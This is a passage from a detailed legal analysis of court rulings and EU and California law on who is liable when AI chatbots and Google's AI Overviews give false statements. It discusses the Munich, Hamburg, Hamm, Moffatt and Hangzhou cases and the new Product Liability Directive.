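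Google next argued that liability would endanger the search function. The Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines in 2018 because people could not use the internet without them, and a duty to check every page in advance would make them impossible to run. The Munich court accepted this for links but not for overviews. Links alone allow users to navigate the mass of data, so a search engine can operate without overviews, as Google's did for more than two decades. Google also asserted that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it offered no evidence.

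A 2013 Federal Court of Justice ruling on autocomplete was closer to the facts of the Munich case. It held that Google was in principle responsible for its suggested search terms, but did not have to act until it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court distinguished AI Overviews from autocomplete, reasoning that an overview answers a question rather than proposing one.

The court's most persuasive reply was that some victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the operators of the linked websites, because those operators had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a company would have no remedy against an invented claim that took some investigation to disprove. The court also saw no practical need for that restriction. A search engine cannot easily check whether a stranger's website is accurate, but Google can compare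 an overview with the pages it cites without contacting anyone. Google had not done so even after the publishers complained.

To show that some accusations were justified, Google also submitted poor reviews from rating sites and forums, in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions, unfriendly service and unwarranted payment reminders. This was not enough, partly because German courts place the burden of proving a seriously damaging factual claim on whoever makes it, a rule they borrow from criminal defamation law. The anonymous reviews could not prove the claims, and none described customers who had subscribed unknowingly.

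The court analysed the opening accusation of dubious practices differently because it classed the accusation as an opinion. The German constitution protects opinions even when they are harsh or given without reasons. But this opinion rested on the false claim of a connection with the other companies, which weakened its protection. The court also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it. The court saw the overview mainly as part of Google's commercial activity and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate.

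### What the order covers

The order forbids eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, as they appeared in the two overviews. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000, with detention of its managers as a fallback. The court refused to limit the order to Germany.

Google argued that no order was necessary because its system had revised the text through machine learning and the accusations no longer appeared. The court answered that overviews vary and the old claims could return. Legally, Google could have removed that risk by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, but it had not signed one.

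German courts normally treat an injunction tied to particular overviews as also covering statements with the same essential content, which makes it harder to evade. A new accusation on another subject would still need a new application.

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first was to prohibit the claim that they worked with a certain debt collection agency. The court did not consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers' affidavit did not address it. The second was to prohibit the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious manner. The court held that neither overview contained this claim and that readers could at most have inferred it. This is hard to follow, because the overview of 20 January, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a "known scam" that does those things. The publishers each had to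 pay 10% of the court costs, and Google the remaining 80%.

The publishers sought an interim injunction rather than damages, so they only had to make their case credible, for example by affidavit. The full proceedings could still lead to a different result. If the publishers later claim compensation for lost sales, they will generally have to prove that Google acted intentionally or negligently. They would then face much the same dispute as American claimants over which precautions a careful developer takes.

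The court also said that one might consider imposing a duty to check an overview only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful. This limit could narrow the ruling considerably, but the court did not have to decide on it because the publishers had notified Google by two routes. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reads the remark as a sign that the court wants careful handling of complaints rather than general monitoring. TCI Rechtsanwälte, however, understand the court to have rejected the system of notice and removal altogether. They ask how Google could then prevent false statements that nobody has reported. Google could stop its AI from making negative statements about anyone, but a user who asks whether a suspicious email is a phishing attempt would then get no useful answer.

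That concern would be more serious if the first false output automatically made Google liable for damages. Under the Munich ruling, the first output exposes Google to a court order and legal costs. Google faces large fines only if it breaches the order, and German courts impose them only if the breach was at least careless. Google therefore has a strong incentive to fix reported errors but a weaker one to prevent errors.

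### The appeal and other German rulings

Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal. A spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters). Google had a month to take the case to the Higher Regional Court. No decision on an appeal appears to have been published by early December 2026.

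Before the Munich ruling, another German court had ordered an AI company to stop making a false statement. On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organizations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding, including Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. Grok wrote that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government and cited a television news program and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. In September, the Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg, 2025) prohibited the claim, again with fines of up to €250,000 per breach. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must now ensure that Grok does not repeat it.

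The Hamburg court dealt with the role of AI in a few sentences. It reasoned that users do not discount a statement because a machine wrote it, and that they may give Grok's posts particular weight because Grok describes its answers as based on facts. In its view, the account's operator had adopted the posts as its own by presenting them on the Grok account. This resembles the Munich reasoning, but the order is a much weaker precedent. The court issued it without a hearing, after the operator had declined to respond, so it did not have to address arguments about links, disclaimers or the Digital Services Act. Grok's reply also appeared publicly under its own name, which made it easier to attribute than a summary surrounded by links to other people's pages.

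Other courts have considered the question under competition law. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the overview was not false. In May 2026 an appeal court in Hamm held a company responsible for its chatbot's statements. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these decisions as converging on the principle that companies are responsible for what their AI systems tell the public.

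A Berlin ruling of 1 June 2026 departs from that pattern. A perfume seller objected that Google's AI listed cheap imitations when users asked for "fragrance twins" of branded perfumes. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the seller's application. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create content of its own. In its view, Google did not steer the content, which depended on what third parties had published.

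Differences between the two cases could explain their outcomes. The perfume seller sued mainly under trademark law, which requires the defendant to use the brand in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court did not find that the AI had invented anything, and the seller expressly declined to argue that Google had ignored a complaint. The courts still disagree about how an ordinary user understands an overview and how far Google controls it. Grünecker prefers the Berlin view, because overviews draw on external sources and wider liability could lead search engines to block too much. That argument works reasonably well for accurate summaries but is much weaker for the Munich claims that appeared in no source, because those claims had no outside author. A higher court could reconcile the rulings by limiting Google's direct responsibility to claims that the cited pages do not support.

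### What a private person can do under data protection law

Neither the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, helped the publishers. The GDPR protects information about living people, and both claimants are companies. The AI Act covers Google, which the court described as a "provider" under the act's definitions, but the court read the parts already in force as allowing an injured party only to complain to a supervisory authority. The act leaves existing remedies in national law intact, so the publishers had to rely on those.

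A person who finds a false statement about themselves in a chatbot's reply can use the GDPR. Its accuracy principle requires whoever is responsible for personal data to keep it accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. The person can demand correction or erasure from the company, complain to a data protection authority free of charge, or go to court, where they can also claim compensation. The authority can order changes and, for a breach of the accuracy principle, impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike in American defamation law, nobody else needs to have read the statement.

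The Austrian privacy organization noyb took this route in April 2024, when it filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block replies mentioning the person but this would also suppress accurate information. The same answer would apply to more serious errors, such as an invented criminal conviction.

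noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned exactly that. A man with no public role had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made it easier to believe. ChatGPT had since begun to search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model, and asked the authority to order its deletion and to fine OpenAI.

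In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities had already written that telling users about ChatGPT's unreliability is useful but not sufficient to comply with the accuracy principle. It is less clear what else a developer must do. Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a trained model itself contains personal data. If it does not, the right to correction may apply only to the model's outputs, and filtering those outputs could satisfy it.

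The procedure is also slow. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and the Irish regulator received it in September 2024. In March 2025, almost eleven months after noyb filed the complaint, the regulator said it was still handling it. noyb directed the Norwegian complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish subsidiary did not make the decisions about ChatGPT. By comparison, Campact obtained its order against Grok within seven weeks of the post, and the Munich publishers obtained theirs less than four months after their first letter.

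Individuals may also be able to use the faster route, since the right to protect one's reputation belonged to people before German courts extended it to companies. However, the Munich court noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, so Google could argue that a private person has to rely on the GDPR instead, a complication the publishers avoided.

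## Wrong answers from chatbots: Air Canada, Hangzhou and Hamm

Walters, Starbuck and the Munich publishers all objected to false statements about themselves. A chatbot can also misinform the people who use it, for example about a refund, a university or a doctor's training. Defamation law does not help those users, so they have to rely mainly on negligence and consumer protection law. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger. A Chinese court later rejected a user's claim against the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, and in May 2026 a German court ruled against a cosmetic clinic.

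### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not grant bereavement fares after the trip.

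Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund within a week. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must prove five things:

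- The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- The defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- The defendant made it negligently.
- The claimant reasonably relied on it.
- The reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their relationship as business and customer. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another part of its website, but Rivers answered that it had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

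The tribunal had little evidence for its finding of negligence. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no precautions to assess and in effect inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. In its defense against Walters, OpenAI presented expert evidence of its efforts to reduce hallucinations. A deployer that documented its testing would have a better defense than Air Canada had.

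The decision became known mainly for another of Air Canada's arguments, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The airline did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if a human agent had given the information, since companies are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

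Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, which he calculated as the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare for the same flights. With interest and tribunal fees, the total was C$812.02. His calculation contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never submitted them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could protect a deployer.

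The decision has less authority than its fame might suggest. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The case may not concern a foundation model. The chatbot answered about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a conventional program with an outdated refund rule could have given the same reply.

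### The Hamm ruling on invented medical titles

The German case did involve a hallucination. Aesthetify GmbH, a company in Recklinghausen, offers cosmetic treatments. Its two managing directors work there as doctors and appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", but neither has completed specialist training. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. All three answers ended with an offer to book an appointment.

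Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association for North Rhine-Westphalia, sent the company a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then had it instructed to respond neutrally to questions containing "Facharzt", the German word for a specialist doctor, and added a filter that removed the word from replies. The company admitted that the answers were false, but it refused to sign an undertaking not to repeat them or to pay the association €260 for the letter. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm granted all its claims.

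The association relied on the law against unfair competition, which bars a business from misleading consumers about its qualifications if this could lead them into a transaction they would otherwise avoid. Registered consumer associations can enforce the rule themselves, so Verbraucherzentrale NRW did not need to find a patient who had believed the chatbot or lost money. It also did not need to prove carelessness to get an injunction. The association sued the company, so the two doctors were not personally liable.

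Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own conduct because the chatbot calculated them from probabilities, no human had decided on them, and nobody could establish whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. The court was willing to assume that the company did not control individual answers. It held Aesthetify responsible because the company had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could set its operating limits, as the quick repair had shown.

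The judges relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about a program that drew up contracts from users' answers. That court had attributed the contracts to the company that offered the program. The Hamm court acknowledged that the older program assembled text people had written in advance, while a chatbot may compose its own. It did not think this difference mattered, since both programs handled each request without human involvement.

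Aesthetify also said that it could not have foreseen the error. An outside firm had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own website texts and frequently asked questions, none of which contained a false title. The court replied that foreseeability matters when a business provides the setting for someone else's violation, as an online marketplace does for its sellers. Because a chatbot is not a separate party, the court treated the violation as the company's own.

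The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even if foreseeability had mattered. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and mistakes about medical qualifications can have serious consequences. A careful company would therefore have expected the question and prevented a hallucinated answer before launching the chatbot. Aesthetify was also responsible for the outside firm's omissions.

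This reasoning is convincing for a few obvious questions but less so for everything a patient might ask. The filter shows that Aesthetify could block an error it already knew about, which is easier than anticipating the next one. The clinic had also advertised genuine specialists among its current and former doctors, and the filter prevents the chatbot from identifying them to patients because it cannot use the word "Facharzt". The court left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that users provoke with leading questions.

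Aesthetify finally argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would also read the doctors' accurate profiles on the website. The court replied, without citing evidence, that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines are less likely than people to make mistakes. Its stronger reply was that Aesthetify would hardly have used a chatbot to communicate with customers if it had expected them to distrust the answers.

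The order bars the company from using the three titles for its directors, with fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. A case summary by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. Published reports up to early December do not show whether Aesthetify has appealed.

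DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes Moffatt and the Hamm ruling as early signs that judges will hold companies to the same standards for a chatbot's statements as for static content. In both cases, however, a company's chatbot had misinformed customers about the company's own business. A company that offers a chatbot for questions on any subject is in a different position.

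### The Hangzhou ruling on an invented campus

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China heard a case about such a chatbot. The court had not published its full judgment by February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The most detailed account of the court's reasoning is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, but CTILS cites a court notice of 29 December 2025 that described it as already in effect.

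*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the claimant, also surnamed Liang, was using the chatbot to research universities for a sibling. On 29 June 2025, the chatbot gave him false information about a campus. Li says the location was wrong, while Sixth Tone, a Chinese English-language news site, reports that the campus did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong. After Liang showed it the admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did so, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed the model and ran the app.

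#### Why the promise did not bind the company

In Chinese law, only people and organizations can make a legally binding declaration of intent. The court held that an AI is neither and cannot serve as a company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the app to communicate an offer of compensation, and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated. The court also found nothing in social or commercial practice that would make it reasonable to rely on such a randomly generated promise.

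The last point depends heavily on the setting. Few people would expect a technology company to pay 100,000 yuan if its chatbot got the location of a campus wrong, but an airline's customers expect it to honor the refund rules on its website. Moffatt did not have to prove that the chatbot's reply was a binding promise, because the claim was for a careless statement. The damages still came close to the refund the chatbot had described.

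#### Why the court required fault

Liang's prospects depended partly on whether the chatbot's output was a product. Chinese law makes producers strictly liable for defective products, whereas a claim about a service generally requires fault. The court classified generative AI as a service, following the name and wording of China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI services. It gave four reasons for not applying strict liability:

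- A general chatbot has no specific purpose, and no workable inspection standard exists for its answers.
- Information is not usually a high danger of the kind for which the Civil Code imposes strict liability.
- The developer cannot adequately foresee or control what the model generates.
- Strict liability could overburden developers and hold back the industry.

In a comment printed with the newspaper report, one of the court's presiding judges added that a model's outputs are never fully reproducible and that strict liability at this stage could have a chilling effect.

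The argument about control does not clearly favor the developer, because strict liability can cover even errors no one could have prevented, and a developer can spread the cost of those errors across all its users through the price. The argument about inspection is stronger, since measured hallucination rates vary so much from test to test. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive nevertheless treats software as a product. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, supports the Hangzhou ruling but notes in the same newspaper that Chinese scholars strongly disagree with one another on the question.

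#### Which duties the developer had

The court described three duties. The first is a strict duty to keep out toxic, harmful or illegal content. Cheng calls this an obligation of result, meaning that the developer is at fault as soon as the model generates such content. No comparable obligation applies to ordinary factual errors. According to CTILS, the court explained that nobody can predict the questions a general chatbot will receive, so the developer was technically unable to check every answer for accuracy.

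The second duty is to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and to warn them again at the relevant moment when important interests are at stake. The company had placed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and the court considered these sufficient. CTILS says the duty to warn again covers professional questions about personal safety or property, which would exclude university admissions, even though choosing a university is an important decision.

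The third duty is to use the accuracy measures common in the industry. The company showed that it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and supplies them to the model before it answers. According to CTILS, the court would expect more of services in areas such as healthcare, psychological counseling and emotional companionship.

The court concluded that the company had met all three duties and was not at fault. It measured care by industry practice, an approach that Goldman criticized in Walters. Under that standard, a company would need to adopt the two-answer remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested only after other developers had done so. In its reported reasoning, the court focused on the company's general precautions and did not discuss whether a reasonable system should have reconsidered its answer when Liang first challenged it.

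#### Why the claim failed on harm as well

Liang said that the false information had made him miss the chance to apply and that he had spent money checking it and pursuing his rights, but he presented no evidence of these losses. The court also found that the answer had not materially influenced his decision about applying. He had disputed it during the conversation and then found the correct information himself, much as Riehl did when ChatGPT accused Walters of embezzlement.

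Liang would therefore have lost under strict liability too, since it still requires harm and causation, so the case is a poor test of how much the difference between a product and a service matters. He also claimed purely economic losses, and under the court's approach, causing such losses is unlawful only if the defendant has breached a duty of care. Injury to health, property or reputation could call for a different analysis. CTILS regards what further precautions the law requires as an open question when a hallucination causes psychological harm or death, especially to children or other vulnerable users. Neither side appealed.

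### Why the outcomes differ

| | Moffatt | Hangzhou | Hamm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Deployer | Developer that also ran the app | Deployer |
| Legal basis | Negligent misrepresentation | Fault-based liability under the Civil Code | Unfair competition |
| Carelessness | Required and found | Required but not found | Not required |
| Reliance | Moffatt bought the tickets | Liang challenged the answer | Potential influence on consumers was enough |
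| Loss | C$650.88 | None proved | Not required |
| Result | C$812.02 for Moffatt | Claim dismissed | Injunction and €260 in costs |

Courts find it easier to blame a deployer when its chatbot gives wrong information about the deployer's own business. Air Canada knew its refund rule and Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications, so each could have tested its chatbot on a short list of likely questions, whereas the Hangzhou company could not have drawn up such a list. A developer that put a chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its subscriptions would be in much the same position as Air Canada.

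Liang might have lost the Hangzhou case whoever the defendant was, because he did not show that he had relied on the chatbot's answer or suffered a loss from it. Moffatt had a screenshot, two tickets and a price difference that the tribunal could calculate. If Moffatt had opened the link and read the correct rule before buying, the claim would probably have failed for lack of reliance. If Liang had missed a deadline because he trusted the chatbot, he could have claimed a loss, but he would still have needed to show that the developer was careless.

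The Hamm claim avoided these problems because the association wanted to stop the statements and recover the cost of its letter. Such a claim suits errors that mislead many customers slightly, since few would sue. It does not compensate anyone who has already chosen a doctor because of an invented title. The same rule would also have been hard to apply to Liang's case, since an invented campus does little to promote a chatbot company's business.

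### California's ban on blaming the AI

Air Canada and Aesthetify both tried to separate themselves from what their chatbots had told customers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) removes the simplest version of that defense. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's harm. The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, presents it in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) as a response to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves, but its text applies to harm of any kind.

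The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to sue, so the claimant still has to prove every element of an existing claim. The California Legislature's amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified what defendants may still argue. Defendants keep every other affirmative defense under the final text, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can also present evidence that another person or organization was partly at fault.

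A developer can therefore still argue that the user's own decision caused the loss, or that no reasonable test would have revealed the error. The second argument is close to the forbidden defense that the model acted by itself, but a developer may still be able to argue that it could not have foreseen what the model would do. Aesthetify argued both that the model acted by itself and that the output was unforeseeable, and in California only the first argument would have failed automatically. The Hangzhou court's point that developers cannot foresee individual outputs would also remain relevant.

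The shared-fault provision lets a deployer blame the developer for an unreliable model, and the developer blame the deployer for using it carelessly. Either can blame a user who ignored a specific warning. The statute refers to the fault of a "person or entity", so a jury presumably cannot reduce the damages by assigning part of the blame to the AI. The ban would have made no difference in Walters, because OpenAI won on meaning, fault and damages without claiming that ChatGPT had acted autonomously.

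### How developers, deployers and users share responsibility

Professionals who pass on a chatbot's answers in their work have the least chance of shifting the blame. Rivers saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of an airline's website against another, but courts do expect lawyers to check their citations. The Chinese news outlet Huanqiu reports that a lawyer in Beijing's Tongzhou district questioned an AI repeatedly until it produced helpful precedents, all of them fictitious, and submitted them to the court. The judge held that lawyers must verify such material before filing it. In December 2025 the case was added to the national database that guides Chinese courts. Its guidance calls for criticism and education in minor cases and refers judges to a provision on obstructing litigation, which allows fines and detention, for more serious ones.

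A court can punish a lawyer in this way even if nobody has suffered the kind of loss that Liang failed to prove. Xie Hongfei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Huanqiu that fictitious cases waste the court's time and damage its credibility even if the judge does not rely on them. Lawyers in American federal courts have a similar duty. When they sign a filing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. This duty existed long before chatbots, and looking up a citation takes a few minutes. Failing to do so can lead to large penalties, such as the $110,000 sanctions order against two attorneys mentioned earlier.

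Ordinary customers lack a lawyer's training and often cannot check an answer except by asking the same company again. Moffatt and Hamm hold the deployer responsible for wrong answers given to these customers, even though the deployer cannot retrain the underlying model. Under German competition law, Aesthetify was liable to the consumer association for the outside firm's mistakes as well as its own. Its contract with that firm would determine whether it could recover its costs, and a small clinic may have little power to negotiate such terms with a large developer.

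Users who consult a general-purpose chatbot directly have no separate deployer to sue. Under the Hangzhou standard, they bear the loss from an ordinary factual error if the developer displayed clear warnings and used common accuracy measures. Developers therefore have a reason to match their competitors' accuracy measures but little reason to exceed them.

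## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The Hangzhou court treated a chatbot's output as a service, so the user had to prove fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) instead treats software and AI systems as products, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defects in them. Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 law that the directive replaces.

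This strict liability covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover lost money or a damaged reputation by themselves, so it would have helped few, if any, of the claimants in the cases described so far.

### When and where it applies

The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products launched "after 9 December", while the old law covered those launched before that date, so neither covered products launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

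The 1985 law still governs older products. For example, it covers a chatbot released in November 2026, even if the chatbot gives a harmful answer the following January. An update that amounts to a substantial modification can bring such a chatbot under the new rules, for example by changing its purpose and creating a new hazard that the developer's first risk assessment did not foresee. Developers replace their models often, so the new rules should reach most chatbots fairly soon.

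Each member state must turn the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so. Twelve states had prepared drafts and seven had taken earlier steps, but the firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian software developer. Austria had consulted on a draft, but by 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

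These delays matter to victims because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Someone injured in a state that misses the deadline must rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

### Which software counts, and who is liable for it

The directive covers software whether users install it or reach it through the cloud, and whether or not they pay for it, provided that the company supplies it in the course of business. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it non-commercially. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

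The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells the system under its own name, even if another firm built it. A victim can claim the full amount from the company whose brand is on a chatbot or, if the underlying model is defective, from the model's developer. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, as most leading developers are, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Professionals who only use AI in their work do not become manufacturers. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. The adviser remains responsible for the letters under the existing rules.

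#### Whether a false answer is just information

Recital 13 could exclude many hallucinations from the directive's scope. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain the binding articles and help courts interpret them. Recital 13 states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of media files or e-books. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also only information.

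The developer could cite the Court of Justice's 2021 judgment in Krone, decided under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that harmful advice does not make the newspaper a defective product, as Mantrov explains in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*.

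*OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, an article from the regulatory news service MLex, suggests that a model may differ from the simple finished product in Krone. A model might be a component of a larger product, or a "related service" that the product needs in order to work. The directive's own example of a related service is live traffic data for a navigation system, so it clearly covers some supplies of information.

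It seems stronger to reply that a chatbot produces the false answer by running, whereas there was nothing wrong with the newspaper as a physical object. According to recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution", and under recital 32, manufacturers who design a product that can behave unexpectedly remain liable for its harmful behavior. Still, the chatbot's user, like the newspaper's reader, is hurt by believing what they read. The developer's argument would be much weaker if nobody read the output, for instance if an insulin pump automatically delivered a dose that a model had calculated.

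The boundary between software and services is also uncertain. The directive covers software supplied as an online service, but not services as such. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* describes this boundary as a key issue on which the Court of Justice has yet to rule, but says that at least some of the consumer offerings it examines will probably count as software.

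### What the claimant must prove

#### A defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a chatbot that is merely unhelpful is not defective. A court considers how the company presents the product, who is meant to use it and how people can be expected to use it, including some foreseeable misuse by children or inattentive adults. If the purpose of a product is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so. The directive gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations could be another.

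Under the Directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The general disclaimers that helped the developers in Walters and Hangzhou would therefore count for less, although a court could still consider them as part of the product's presentation. A claimant cannot establish a defect merely by showing that a competitor's model or a later version hallucinates less.

#### Recognised damage

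Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for the kinds of damage it lists. The table applies that list to losses an AI error might cause.

| Loss | Can an individual claim for it? |
|---|---|
| Treatment costs and lost income after an injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm that a doctor certifies | Yes |
| Pain and suffering after an injury | If national law allows it |
| Damage to a home or a private car | Yes |
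| Damage to a machine used only for work | No |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Deleted business files | No |
| Money lost on an investment | No |
| Damaged reputation, breach of privacy or discrimination | Not by itself |

Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* cites a chatbot that induces a user to self-harm as an example of psychological damage. Victims who have no claim under the directive can still use other laws, such as national rules on negligence or contract.

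#### Evidence

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Outsiders know little about how a developer built and tested its model, so the directive requires the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. This evidence could include test results or earlier complaints. The developer may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate, and the court can restrict access to trade secrets.

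The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), estimated that disclosure would cost companies about €26,000 a year in total, which suggests that the government did not expect many disclosure orders. The law firm Covington (2025), however, expects the new rules to lead to more claims.

The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

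- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which could include a rule in the AI Act.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and adds that claimants do not have to explain how the AI works. The developer can rebut all these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts appear to set a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the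 directive.

### What the developer can say in its defense

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. A developer loses this defense if the defect lies in software it still controls, for instance because it can send updates. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

Another defense applies if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers will find this hard to prove for hallucination in general, because researchers have studied it for years, but they might raise this defense for a very unusual error. Covington lists Germany among nine states that have kept the defense in their laws or drafts, while Finland's draft does not include it.

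A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the damage, but not because a third party contributed to it. Terms of service cannot exclude or cap the developer's liability to the victim. Claimants generally have three years to sue after they discover the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market.

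### Three invented cases

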